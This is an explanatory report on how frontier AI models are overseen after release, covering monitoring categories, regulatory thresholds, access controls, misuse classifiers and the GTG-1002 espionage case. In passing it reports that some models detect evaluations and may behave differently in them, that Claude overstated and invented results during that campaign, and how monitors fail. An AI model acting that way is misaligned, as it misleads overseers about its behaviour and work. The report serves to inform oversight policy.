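# How frontier AI models are overseen after release

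## What is overseen after a frontier model is released?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model is released when people outside the company that trained it can first use it, whether they are a few vetted customers or the whole public. After release, companies and public authorities oversee the model by monitoring how it behaves in use, restricting or withdrawing it when something goes wrong, and answering for it to others.

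### How a released model runs

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and software that computes with them. Developers usually keep the parameters of their most capable models in data centres, and users reach the model over the internet. When someone types a question into a chat application, the application sends the text to a data centre, often with material that the user never sees, such as standing instructions from the company that built the application. Software there splits the text into tokens, the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes. The model computes how probable each possible next token is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. It then sends the answer back to the user's screen.

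Requests to a closed model pass through computers that a company controls, so the company can in principle record them, block them or take the model offline. Most oversight of running models depends on this control. It doesn't extend to open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and run them on their own machines.

One model can reach people by several routes. The developer may offer it in a chat application of its own. It may also sell access through a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers with no chat window involved. A cloud company may sell the same access to its own customers, and any of these customers may build the model into a product under another name. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, run behind a chatbot, a coding agent and an agent for office work, while most of the company's revenue comes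 from businesses that pay for the models by use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). (An agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Anthropic's Claude through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) puts sales through these intermediaries at 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

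A release can also happen in stages. OpenAI introduced its personal agents, called dots, in September 2026, at first only on its Pro plans and some business plans. On several of these plans, the agents were not available in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that in December OpenAI opened them to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, but still limited their payment service to the United States. Two people who use the same product in the same week may therefore be using quite different systems.

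### Four parties to one conversation

Take a passenger whose flight has just fallen through and who opens the help chat on an airline's website to ask about a refund. The airline didn't train the model that answers. It rents one from an AI company, by way of its cloud account, and has added its own instructions and its refund rules. Four parties have a hand in the answer:

- The developer is the AI company that trained the model. EU law calls it the provider of the model.
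- The cloud host is the company that runs the model on its computers for the airline.
- The operator is the airline, which has put someone else's model into its own service. Laws use other words for this role, among them "deployer" and "service provider".
- The user is the passenger.

One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic is both developer and operator in its own chat application. Google is developer, cloud host and operator, because it trains the Gemini models, sells access to them and offers them to the public in the Gemini app. The companies' commercial relationships also overlap. In its stock-market filing, quoted by Hindustan Times, Anthropic describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

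Suppose the chat now promises a refund that the airline doesn't give. The airline knows its own rules and will hear the complaint, but it may not know that the developer changed the model last week. The developer knows about the change but not the refund rules, and it may never see the conversation. The host can tell that the service was running. The passenger can see the answer but has no way of knowing that it is false. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites earlier research for the general point that developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information. The law on which of them must act differs from country to country.

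### The scale of use

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users in December 2026, according to OpenAI figures reported by Mediasat. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 28 October 2026 that the company's model APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (Search Engine Roundtable, *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%*, 2026), up from 7 billion a year earlier (Google, 2025). The wording of Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) suggests that this count covers only what customers send and receive directly through the API, so it would exclude the Gemini app, which has one billion users.

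These are the companies' own numbers, and a count of people can't be compared with a count of tokens, but they give a sense of how large the task is. If a person reads about 300 tokens a minute, keeping up with Google's API traffic alone would take more than 100 million people reading day and night. Anyone monitoring a model at this scale has to rely on samples, software that does the reading, or complaints.

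### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test their models before release, and Rao and colleagues call these tests valuable. Testers can find a fault before it hurts anyone, which checks after release cannot guarantee. But most tests take place in controlled settings, and a model that passes them may still fail in use.

Testing before release can miss rare faults, partly because a model draws each token according to probabilities and so can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gave a harmful answer to one in every 100,000 requests of a certain kind, a developer who tried 10,000 such requests before release would have about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers (0.99999 to the power of 10,000 is roughly 0.905). If 1.2 billion people then each sent one such request a week, the model would give about 12,000 harmful answers a week. The fault rate here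 is invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare fault in a service of that size.

People also use a model in ways its testers didn't anticipate. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer side of ChatGPT, said in November 2026 that people had at first used it mostly for help with writing and code, but over the past year had moved into looking up people, places and products and asking about finance and health (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*). His remarks rest on OpenAI's own data. A wrong answer about a medicine can be more serious than a clumsy sentence in a cover letter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that what a frontier model can do depends on the context, the wording of the request, the tools attached to it and the other software around it. A developer can't test a combination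 of these that a customer only assembles after release. The paper also describes existing methods for anticipating misuse as immature and finds that most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically.

The product itself can also change after release. Between September and December 2026, OpenAI enabled its dots to sign in to websites with the user's permission and to make purchases if the user confirmed each payment, according to Mediasat. An assessment of the September version would not have covered mistaken purchases. Such changes also affect operators. At a NIST workshop, one participant described the difficulty of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" while making sure that somebody can monitor each new feature properly.

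The last reason is that the tests themselves may be unreliable. Researchers have found that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. Rao and colleagues conclude only that this raises the suspicion that such models behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. A developer therefore can't assume that good behaviour in the laboratory will carry over, and observing the model in real use is one way to check whether it does.

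### What NIST means by monitoring

In NIST AI 800-4, a report from the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Rao and colleagues define "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system has gone into "at least partial working operation in production or application", so a trial with a handful of customers counts. They define "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. They cover only measurements of the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out the wider economy and the spread of AI through society.

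The researchers surveyed literature and opinion. They began with 23 papers that described real cases of monitoring or proposed ways to do it, and drew up a first set of categories from these. In April and May 2025 the Center held three workshops, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers followed up citations and participants' suggestions until they had 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme. The result is a good guide to which monitoring topics practitioners and academics discuss, but it doesn't measure how much monitoring companies do. The workshops also took place well before agents such as dots came on the market.

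From this material came six categories. The questions in the table are NIST's; the examples apply them to the airline's help chat.

| Category | NIST's question | Example for the help chat |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | After a model update, staff check whether the chat still gives the correct refund rule. |
| Operations | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Engineers track how long answers take when a storm grounds flights and thousands of people write at once. |
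| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | The airline surveys passengers to learn whether they knew they were talking to a machine and understood its answers. |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | A filter looks for messages that try to trick the chat into revealing another passenger's booking. |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | A lawyer reviews whether the airline stores the conversations as privacy law demands. |
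| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Researchers compare whether passengers who write in a minority language get worse advice, across every airline that uses the model. |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. The false refund promise, for example, is a functional failure, misleads a customer, and may break consumer law in some countries. The category of large-scale impacts is also hard to reconcile with the report's own limits, because nobody can judge whether a system promotes human flourishing by measuring the system alone. NIST avoids this problem by defining the category in terms of system properties that have wide effects, such as the quality of answers in different languages.

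Attention to the six areas is also uneven. The workshops and the literature both contained relatively little on operations and compliance. Workshop participants discussed human factors more than the papers did, while the papers covered security more. Rao and colleagues suggest that the difference on human factors may reflect a gap in research, with people who run AI systems facing problems that few academics have studied.

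### Watching, acting and accounting

All six categories concern measurement, which is only part of oversight. Someone who finds a fault still has to act on it and may have to report it to others, so it helps to treat measuring, acting and reporting as separate tasks.

Watching means finding out what a system does when people use it. In the airline's case, an employee may read a sample of conversations, or a classifier (a smaller model that labels requests or answers) may flag every answer that promises money. NIST's definition of monitoring covers only this task.

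Acting means changing what the system does or who can use it. The airline can correct its instructions to the model or switch off the chat. The developer can return to the earlier version of the model (a rollback) or close the account of a customer who misuses it. Whoever notices the problem can't always take these steps. A participant in NIST's workshops complained that it was unclear what the plan was after somebody detected an anomaly.

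Accounting means giving people outside the company the information they need to judge what happened and how the company responded. The airline may owe an explanation to the passengers it misled, and the developer may have to report to a regulator if the law counts the event as a serious incident. A company can do the other two tasks well and still fail at this one if it fixes a fault without telling the other operators of the same model, who then have to find it themselves.

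People disagree about how closely auditing should be tied to monitoring. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position*, want governments to collect and connect three kinds of information: how companies integrate and use models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and wider effects follow. They argue that nobody can reduce the harm from AI without knowing which uses cause it, which takes evidence linking uses to outcomes. In the airline's case, the developer's records would show the change to the model and the airline's would show the complaints, so only someone with both could establish that the change caused the complaints. But sharing records can conflict with users' privacy, because conversations contain personal data that a company can't always lawfully pass on. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings from March 2026, still lists the relationship between monitoring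 and auditing as an open question.

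## What makes a model or service large enough to be regulated?

Lawmakers usually use a test of size to decide which companies must account for how their AI models behave in use. Some measure the computation used to train the model, some the developer's revenue, and some the number of people who use the service. Different companies meet each test, so a model can fall under strict rules in one jurisdiction but not in another.

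### Training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters over and over until it predicts its training data well, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. Laws count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step such as a multiplication. For many large language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple approximation:

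C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

That model would fall just under the EU's main threshold. The AI Act currently presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). A model with these capabilities is a systemic-risk model, and its developer has extra safety duties. The developer can contest the presumption but must supply the evidence, and the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

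The Commission uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to decide which models count as general-purpose, and these models must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The 10^23 threshold comes from its guidelines, which don't bind developers, whereas the 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself. A model can exceed the lower threshold and still not be general-purpose, for example if it took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech.

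California's training-compute threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). AGORA's text of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

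Both laws count computation beyond the first training run. California includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. The Commission also includes fine-tuning, along with the computation a developer uses to generate non-public training data, even if it throws most of the data away. Developers often keep training a model after releasing it, so the model can cross a threshold while people are using it. The Commission therefore expects developers below 10^25 FLOP to track the total throughout the model's life.

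### Revenue, users and designation

California's revenue test applies only to developers that meet the compute test. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have more duties than other frontier developers. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators raised it and excluded models below the compute threshold to address opponents' concerns.

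China's rules on "human-like interaction services", which took effect on 15 July 2026, use thresholds based on user numbers. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual friend. Customer service, work assistants and educational services are exempt if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. Providers must complete a safety assessment before launch, whatever the size of the service. They must complete another when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains.

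The European Commission may also designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as a systemic-risk model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. How widely a model is used matters because the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a significant impact on the EU market "due to their reach". According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must wait at least six months after designation to ask for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

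| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | Training compute and type of output | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Basic duties for the developer |
| EU: presumption of systemic risk | Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | Extra safety duties, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
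| EU: designation | Capabilities or impact, including reach | A Commission decision based on Annex XIII | The same extra duties |
| California: frontier developer | Training compute, including later changes | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident-reporting duties |
| California: large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue with affiliates | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million a year | Further duties, including a published safety framework |
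| China: human-like interaction service | Users | 1 million registered or 100,000 active in a month | A further safety assessment |

### Two invented models

Suppose a firm with $200 million in annual revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and offers it as a companion chatbot, which has 50 million monthly users. A second firm, with revenue well above $500 million, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and sells it to 2,000 vetted customers for office work and research. Both firms do business in the EU and California, and each has a Chinese subsidiary that offers its service in China.

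The companion model is general-purpose under the EU guidelines because it generates language and its training compute is 50 times the 10^23 FLOP threshold. It has only half the compute needed for the presumption of systemic risk, so its developer has no extra duties unless the Commission designates the model. The number of users would be a reason to consider designation. The developer could reply that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and that its model lacks them. The Commission could respond that Article 51 allows designation for equivalent impact as well as equivalent capabilities.

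In California, SB 53 doesn't cover the companion model, because it was trained with a twentieth of the necessary compute and the number of users doesn't affect whether the law applies. Even if the firm's revenue tripled to $600 million, it would not be a large frontier developer, because it would still not meet the compute threshold for a frontier developer. In China, the service has 500 times the monthly users needed to trigger a further assessment. The subsidiary matters here because Latham & Watkins think the Chinese rules are unlikely to extend to providers based abroad.

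The office model's training compute is 30 times the threshold for the EU's presumption and three times the threshold for California's frontier test. Its developer must notify the Commission and counts as a large frontier developer in California. Having only 2,000 customers changes neither result. Vetting them is unlikely to persuade the Commission to lift the classification, because vetting guards against misuse but does not eliminate the risk of it. California's definition of deployment excludes access provided mainly to develop or evaluate the model, but these customers are buying the model to use it.

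China's rules for human-like services don't cover the office model, whatever its size, because it doesn't offer emotional companionship. The country's broader rules on generative AI, which cover services to the public, could still apply.

The compute tests and the user test address different dangers. A highly capable model with 2,000 customers could help one of them carry out a serious cyberattack. A less capable companion chatbot is unlikely to do that, but it could encourage emotional dependence in many people.

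### Compute spent while a model runs

Training compute thresholds don't count the computation a model uses to answer people. A typical language model needs roughly two operations per parameter to write a token. Training takes about six per parameter for each token, because it also includes calculating how to correct the parameters. For the model with 100 billion parameters, a 500-token answer would take about 10^14 FLOP.

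An operator can use much more compute than this on the same question. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, the answer takes about 10^16 FLOP. If the operator's software runs 100 such attempts and picks the best, the total rises to about 10^18 FLOP. The model may then solve problems it would get wrong in one short answer, but its training compute is still 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold.

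*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) criticizes rules that depend on a model's properties. It argues that the abilities and risks of AI systems increasingly come from the surrounding software and the computing power used to run them, as well as from the models themselves. Operators choose much of that software and computing power after release, so a figure from training can't capture their effect.

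The counting rules leave out another source of capability. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The Commission's guidelines count the computation used to generate those outputs if the outputs aren't public, but not the computation used to train the larger model. A small model can therefore benefit from a very large training run that isn't included in its own total. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by the AI developer Cohere, cites growing evidence that more training compute doesn't necessarily mean more risk.

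Defenders of using training compute as the measure mostly accept that it is imperfect, but think the alternatives are worse. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call it currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. They argue that it correlates with capabilities and risks, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. Their argument supports using compute to decide which models to examine, even if compute doesn't show how dangerous each one is.

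A threshold based on training compute can give regulators early warning. A developer has to reserve chips before a large training run, so it can estimate the total compute before the model exists. The Commission requires notice within two weeks once a developer knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which may be months before release. A threshold based on user numbers can't give this warning, because nobody knows how many people will use a product until it is on sale. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run. They also want clearer rules on how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold.

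Training compute is also hard to dispute when a model is far from the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. An error that large would still leave the office model, at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold. But if a model's estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so the model could be on either side of the threshold.

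Regulators could instead count the compute used to run a model, but a total for all users would mostly measure popularity. A simple chatbot with a billion users might use more compute than a powerful research agent with a hundred. A limit on compute per answer would come closer to measuring capability, but operators can change that amount from one task to the next. It seems more practical to keep training compute as a first filter and test models with the tools and running compute that customers will have. The AI Act would allow such testing, since it lets the Commission judge capabilities by benchmarks and other technical methods. The Commission already advises developers who contest a classification to describe the tools they expect the model to use.

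Fixed thresholds also become outdated as computation gets cheaper. More developers can afford 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, so thresholds meant for the most advanced models begin to cover ordinary ones. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can enact them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them and whether outsiders can check. Those criteria favour training compute over most other measures.

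### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate mainly the developer rather than the model. They suggest that a law on frontier AI could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, or on compute. The company would answer for its activities as a whole, so a regulator could examine matters that aren't specific to one model, such as how the company guards its technical secrets or whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

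One proposal is to regulate companies based on how much they spend on frontier AI development. Its proponents compare this with the regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. Frontier development is expensive, and they estimate that only five to ten companies in the United States do it, so a spending test could identify those companies without catching small firms. It would also cover a company that combines several models into one powerful system, even if each model stayed below the compute threshold.

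Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to regulating uses. Such rules raise costs for every business that adopts AI, which can discourage adoption and so indirectly burden development, even though the rules may appear to spare developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep rules for models and uses but give them less weight.

SB 53 partly follows the proposal to regulate companies by their spending. Its heaviest duties apply to large companies, but only those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It also measures a company's size by revenue rather than spending. A new developer with billions of dollars from investors and few sales could train one of the world's most capable models and not count as large under the law, though a spending test would include it.

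Neither version would cover the companion firm. It has 50 million users, but its revenue is below California's threshold, and it probably spends far less on research than a frontier developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan could reply that their proposal concerns dangers such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that it leaves room for other laws on harmful uses. That reply is reasonable for a companion chatbot, because its dangers come largely from how people use it.

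The case for a spending test depends on frontier development remaining expensive. It would weaken if better training methods or distillation let small firms build dangerous models cheaply. California's legislature acknowledged this possibility in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

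## How do developers monitor the use of their models?

The developer does most of the daily monitoring of a closed model, whether or not a law requires it to. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies that twelve AI companies had published by December 2025. All twelve include safeguards for models in use, and nine set conditions for halting a planned deployment. The comparison doesn't test whether the companies keep these commitments.

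OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails another may prevent the harm or raise an alert. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring while it trains a model. Once outsiders can use the model, its trained behaviour and the controls around it matter more. Before a public release, the company runs further safety tests and examines alerts from its employees' use of the model, and outside parties test its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI also says it now monitors frontier models across "most internal and external deployment settings". This monitoring covers every internal deployment that uses tools, but "most" allows for exceptions among outside customers.

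### Usage policies and customer checks

Customers must first accept a usage policy, which sets out what the developer forbids. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, states that the company monitors and enforces its rules, and that anyone who breaks or circumvents them may lose access. OpenAI also gives operators moderation tools for checking their own users. The policy gives OpenAI grounds to act against a customer but does not itself detect violations. In the airline example, the airline accepts the developer's terms, but a passenger using the help chat may never have heard of them.

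The developer can also check who the customer is. For an ordinary account, an email address and a payment card may be enough. For more sensitive uses, the developer can ask for identity documents, proof of employment or an explanation of the planned work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes such checks in its report on safeguards for frontier models. Strong identity checks make it harder to get around a restriction by opening many accounts. But they also require users to give the developer personal data, and they establish only who opened the account. A thief may be using a verified customer's password, or an employee may be misusing their company's access. The developer has also usually checked only the operator, even when the operator has a million users of its own.

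### Tiered access for cyber and biology

Some capabilities are useful to both defenders and attackers. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help a company repair them or help a criminal break in. Tiered access is a compromise between blocking such capabilities for everyone and allowing them for everyone. The public gets a restricted version of the model, and customers who pass further checks get more of its capabilities.

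OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to two levels of capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated a model Critical for cybersecurity for the first time. It judged that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Astra's successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are both rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

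OpenAI began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity to use its models for security work with fewer interruptions, and companies could request access for whole teams. OpenAI restricted access to Astra further, reserving the model's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI introduced a separate cybersecurity product, GPT-6 Cyber.

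OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for giving defenders access because they have a brief and possibly temporary advantage. They should use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can widely obtain the same capabilities. The argument depends on the right defenders passing the checks. A bank with a security department can easily document what it does, but a small hospital running old software may need the help more and have nobody to apply for it.

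In biology, the Frontier Model Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who get a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, so that they can work on vaccines. Verifying users is probably easier here than in cybersecurity, because fewer people have a professional reason to ask. But a mistake may be harder to undo, because nobody can recall a pathogen the way a company can patch software after an attack.

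For customers with extra access, the Forum suggests monitoring for logins from unexpected places, suspicious patterns of API calls and attempts to get around restrictions. But it says access controls without detailed monitoring might be more appropriate for customers who handle classified or otherwise sensitive information. As a result, some of the customers with the most powerful versions of a model may be among those the developer can observe least.

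### Classifiers and routing

Once a customer has access, software checks the requests and answers. Developers use several kinds of classifier, which differ in cost and in the information they work from:

- **A prompted language model** receives the text with an instruction such as to label it harmful or harmless. Developers can set one up quickly, but running a second large model on every message is slow and expensive.
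- **A custom-trained classifier** has learned from many labelled examples. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for instance, has 12 billion parameters. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples, which it generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Such a classifier can check an answer while the model is still writing it.
- **A probe** is a very small classifier that works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. It adds little delay and may pick up a problem that the text doesn't show. Developers usually have to retrain it for each new version of the model.

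Developers can combine monitoring methods, for example by running a probe that uses little compute on everything and a classifier that uses more on whatever the probe flags. Intent is hard to detect with any of these methods. A question about a flaw in a web server may be worded identically whether it comes from the server's owner or an attacker. A classifier that gets one message at a time also lacks the context that would reveal a plan spread over many conversations or accounts.

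When a classifier flags something, the developer's software can block the answer, change it, end the session, pass the case to a person or route the request to a weaker model. In February 2026, OpenAI began routing requests to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that showed signs of cyber risk to the older GPT-5.2. False alarms do less harm under routing than under blocking, since an innocent programmer still gets an answer, though a worse one. But unless the developer announces the switch, the programmer may not know why the quality has dropped, and an operator may get inconsistent results from what it believes is one model. A real attacker still gets whatever help the weaker model can give.

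### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose people hold one billion conversations with a model each day, and one in a million, or 1,000 in total, is serious misuse. If the classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, it will flag 950 cases of misuse and about one million harmless conversations. These figures are invented, but the accuracy rates are generous.

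If p is the share of conversations that are misuse, s the share of misuse the classifier catches and f the share of harmless conversations it flags, then

share of flags that are real = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

With p = 0.000001, s = 0.95 and f = 0.001, the result is about 0.00095. Fewer than one flag in a thousand points to real misuse. The developer could now add a second review that keeps 90% of the real cases and only 0.1% of the false alarms:

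| Stage | Serious misuse | Harmless conversations | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations in a day | 1,000 | about 1 billion | 0.0001% |
| After the classifier | 950 | about 1 million | about 0.1% |
| After the second review | 855 | about 1,000 | about 46% |

The second review leaves few enough cases for people to check. If a person needs two minutes per case and works eight hours, checking every flag from the classifier would take more than 4,000 people, but eight could check the cases that remain after the second review. However, the two stages together miss 145 of the 1,000 real cases.

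This result assumes that the two stages make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful. The second reviewer may be another language model that learned from similar examples and reads the same text. If the classifier mistakes a security teacher's exercise for an attack, the reviewer probably will too. A human reviewer isn't fully independent either, especially after being told that the software flagged the conversation. Suppose the reviewer keeps 10% of the false alarms instead of 0.1%. About 100,000 harmless conversations would then remain alongside the 855 real cases, so fewer than one in a hundred of the remaining flags would be real. Both models may also miss the same harmful request if it looks innocent. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately, since parts that work well alone can still fail in combination.

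Making the classifier less sensitive doesn't solve the problem. If a less sensitive setting cut false alarms tenfold but caught only 80% of misuse, the classifier would flag 800 real cases and about 100,000 false ones. The developer would miss 150 more real cases, and most flags would still be false. Looking at accounts instead of single conversations may work better. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a customer who holds 20 harmless conversations has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of two or more flags, if the errors are independent. Someone who holds five conversations for serious misuse would almost certainly get at least two. But false alarms also cluster on certain accounts, because professional security testers ask suspicious-looking questions every day.

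### Stored conversations and account bans

A developer can compare conversations over time only if it has kept them. Stored logs let investigators find patterns that a classifier missed during the conversations. Investigators can also learn from the logs what kinds of misuse the classifier tends to miss, and the developer can use those findings to retrain it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring after release among the sources for the company's risk assessments, which the company may continue after deployment.

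A single request is sometimes too little to judge by. In what OpenAI calls adversarial distillation, someone trains a model on another model's outputs without the developer's permission, and many of the requests may be ordinary coding questions. The resulting model can acquire similar abilities without the original's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes investigations into coordinated attempts to extract capabilities, along with classifiers and protections in the API. The company particularly wants to protect the model's intermediate reasoning, which can contain information that the final answer leaves out. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered this reasoning in an average of 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OpenAI changed both the model and the safeguards, so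 the figures don't show how much each contributed to the drop. Real attackers may also try methods that the company's automated attackers didn't.

People usually have to settle the difficult cases. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, for example, authorised employees can assess flagged content when the automated classifier's confidence is too low. Human reviewers may understand context better than software, but they are slow, and they have to read what customers wrote. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated monitoring with human checking as an open question.

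If the reviewers confirm serious misuse, the developer can close the account. This is much less drastic than changing or withdrawing the model, which affects every customer. But the person behind the account can try again under another name, go to a competitor or download an open-weight model. A mistaken ban can also do serious harm, especially to a small company that has built its product on the model.

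### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Developers also publish threat reports about misuse they have found. One of the best known is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its coding agent. It attributed the activity to a group it called GTG-1002, and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work.

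During the ten-day inquiry, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic first noticed it. The company said it had since improved its classifiers and was working to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

In this case, monitoring after release found a particular group attacking particular organisations, which no test before release could have found. But the monitoring didn't stop the campaign before the first break-ins. The report also gives no way to estimate how many similar campaigns Anthropic missed.

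Security specialists criticised the report for omitting indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses or fingerprints of malicious files, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, called the report odd and objected to the complete lack of indicators. He expected that existing defences would mostly have caught the tools involved. Critics also doubted how independently the AI had worked, which outsiders couldn't determine without the logs. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had often overstated its results and sometimes invented them.

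A developer may have good reasons to withhold details, since publishing them could expose victims or show attackers how it detects misuse. It can also pass indicators to the authorities privately. The objection still has force, because Anthropic alone decided what defenders in general would learn. It had found and investigated the misuse, chosen whom to warn and written the only detailed public account. California's SB 53, which requires developers to report incidents, had not yet taken effect.

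OpenAI's November 2026 arrangements leave the company with much of the same discretion. EconoTimes reports that employees can flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure, and that disagreements go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Staff can therefore object if the company doesn't disclose an incident, but outsiders don't get access to the logs. Judging whether outside checks on developers work better requires evidence from real incidents.

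### Monitoring and privacy

An investigation like Anthropic's depends on records that many customers would rather the developer didn't keep. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and companies paste in contracts and unpublished code. Keeping this material longer lets investigators reconstruct more, but it also increases the amount that a thief or a careless employee could expose.

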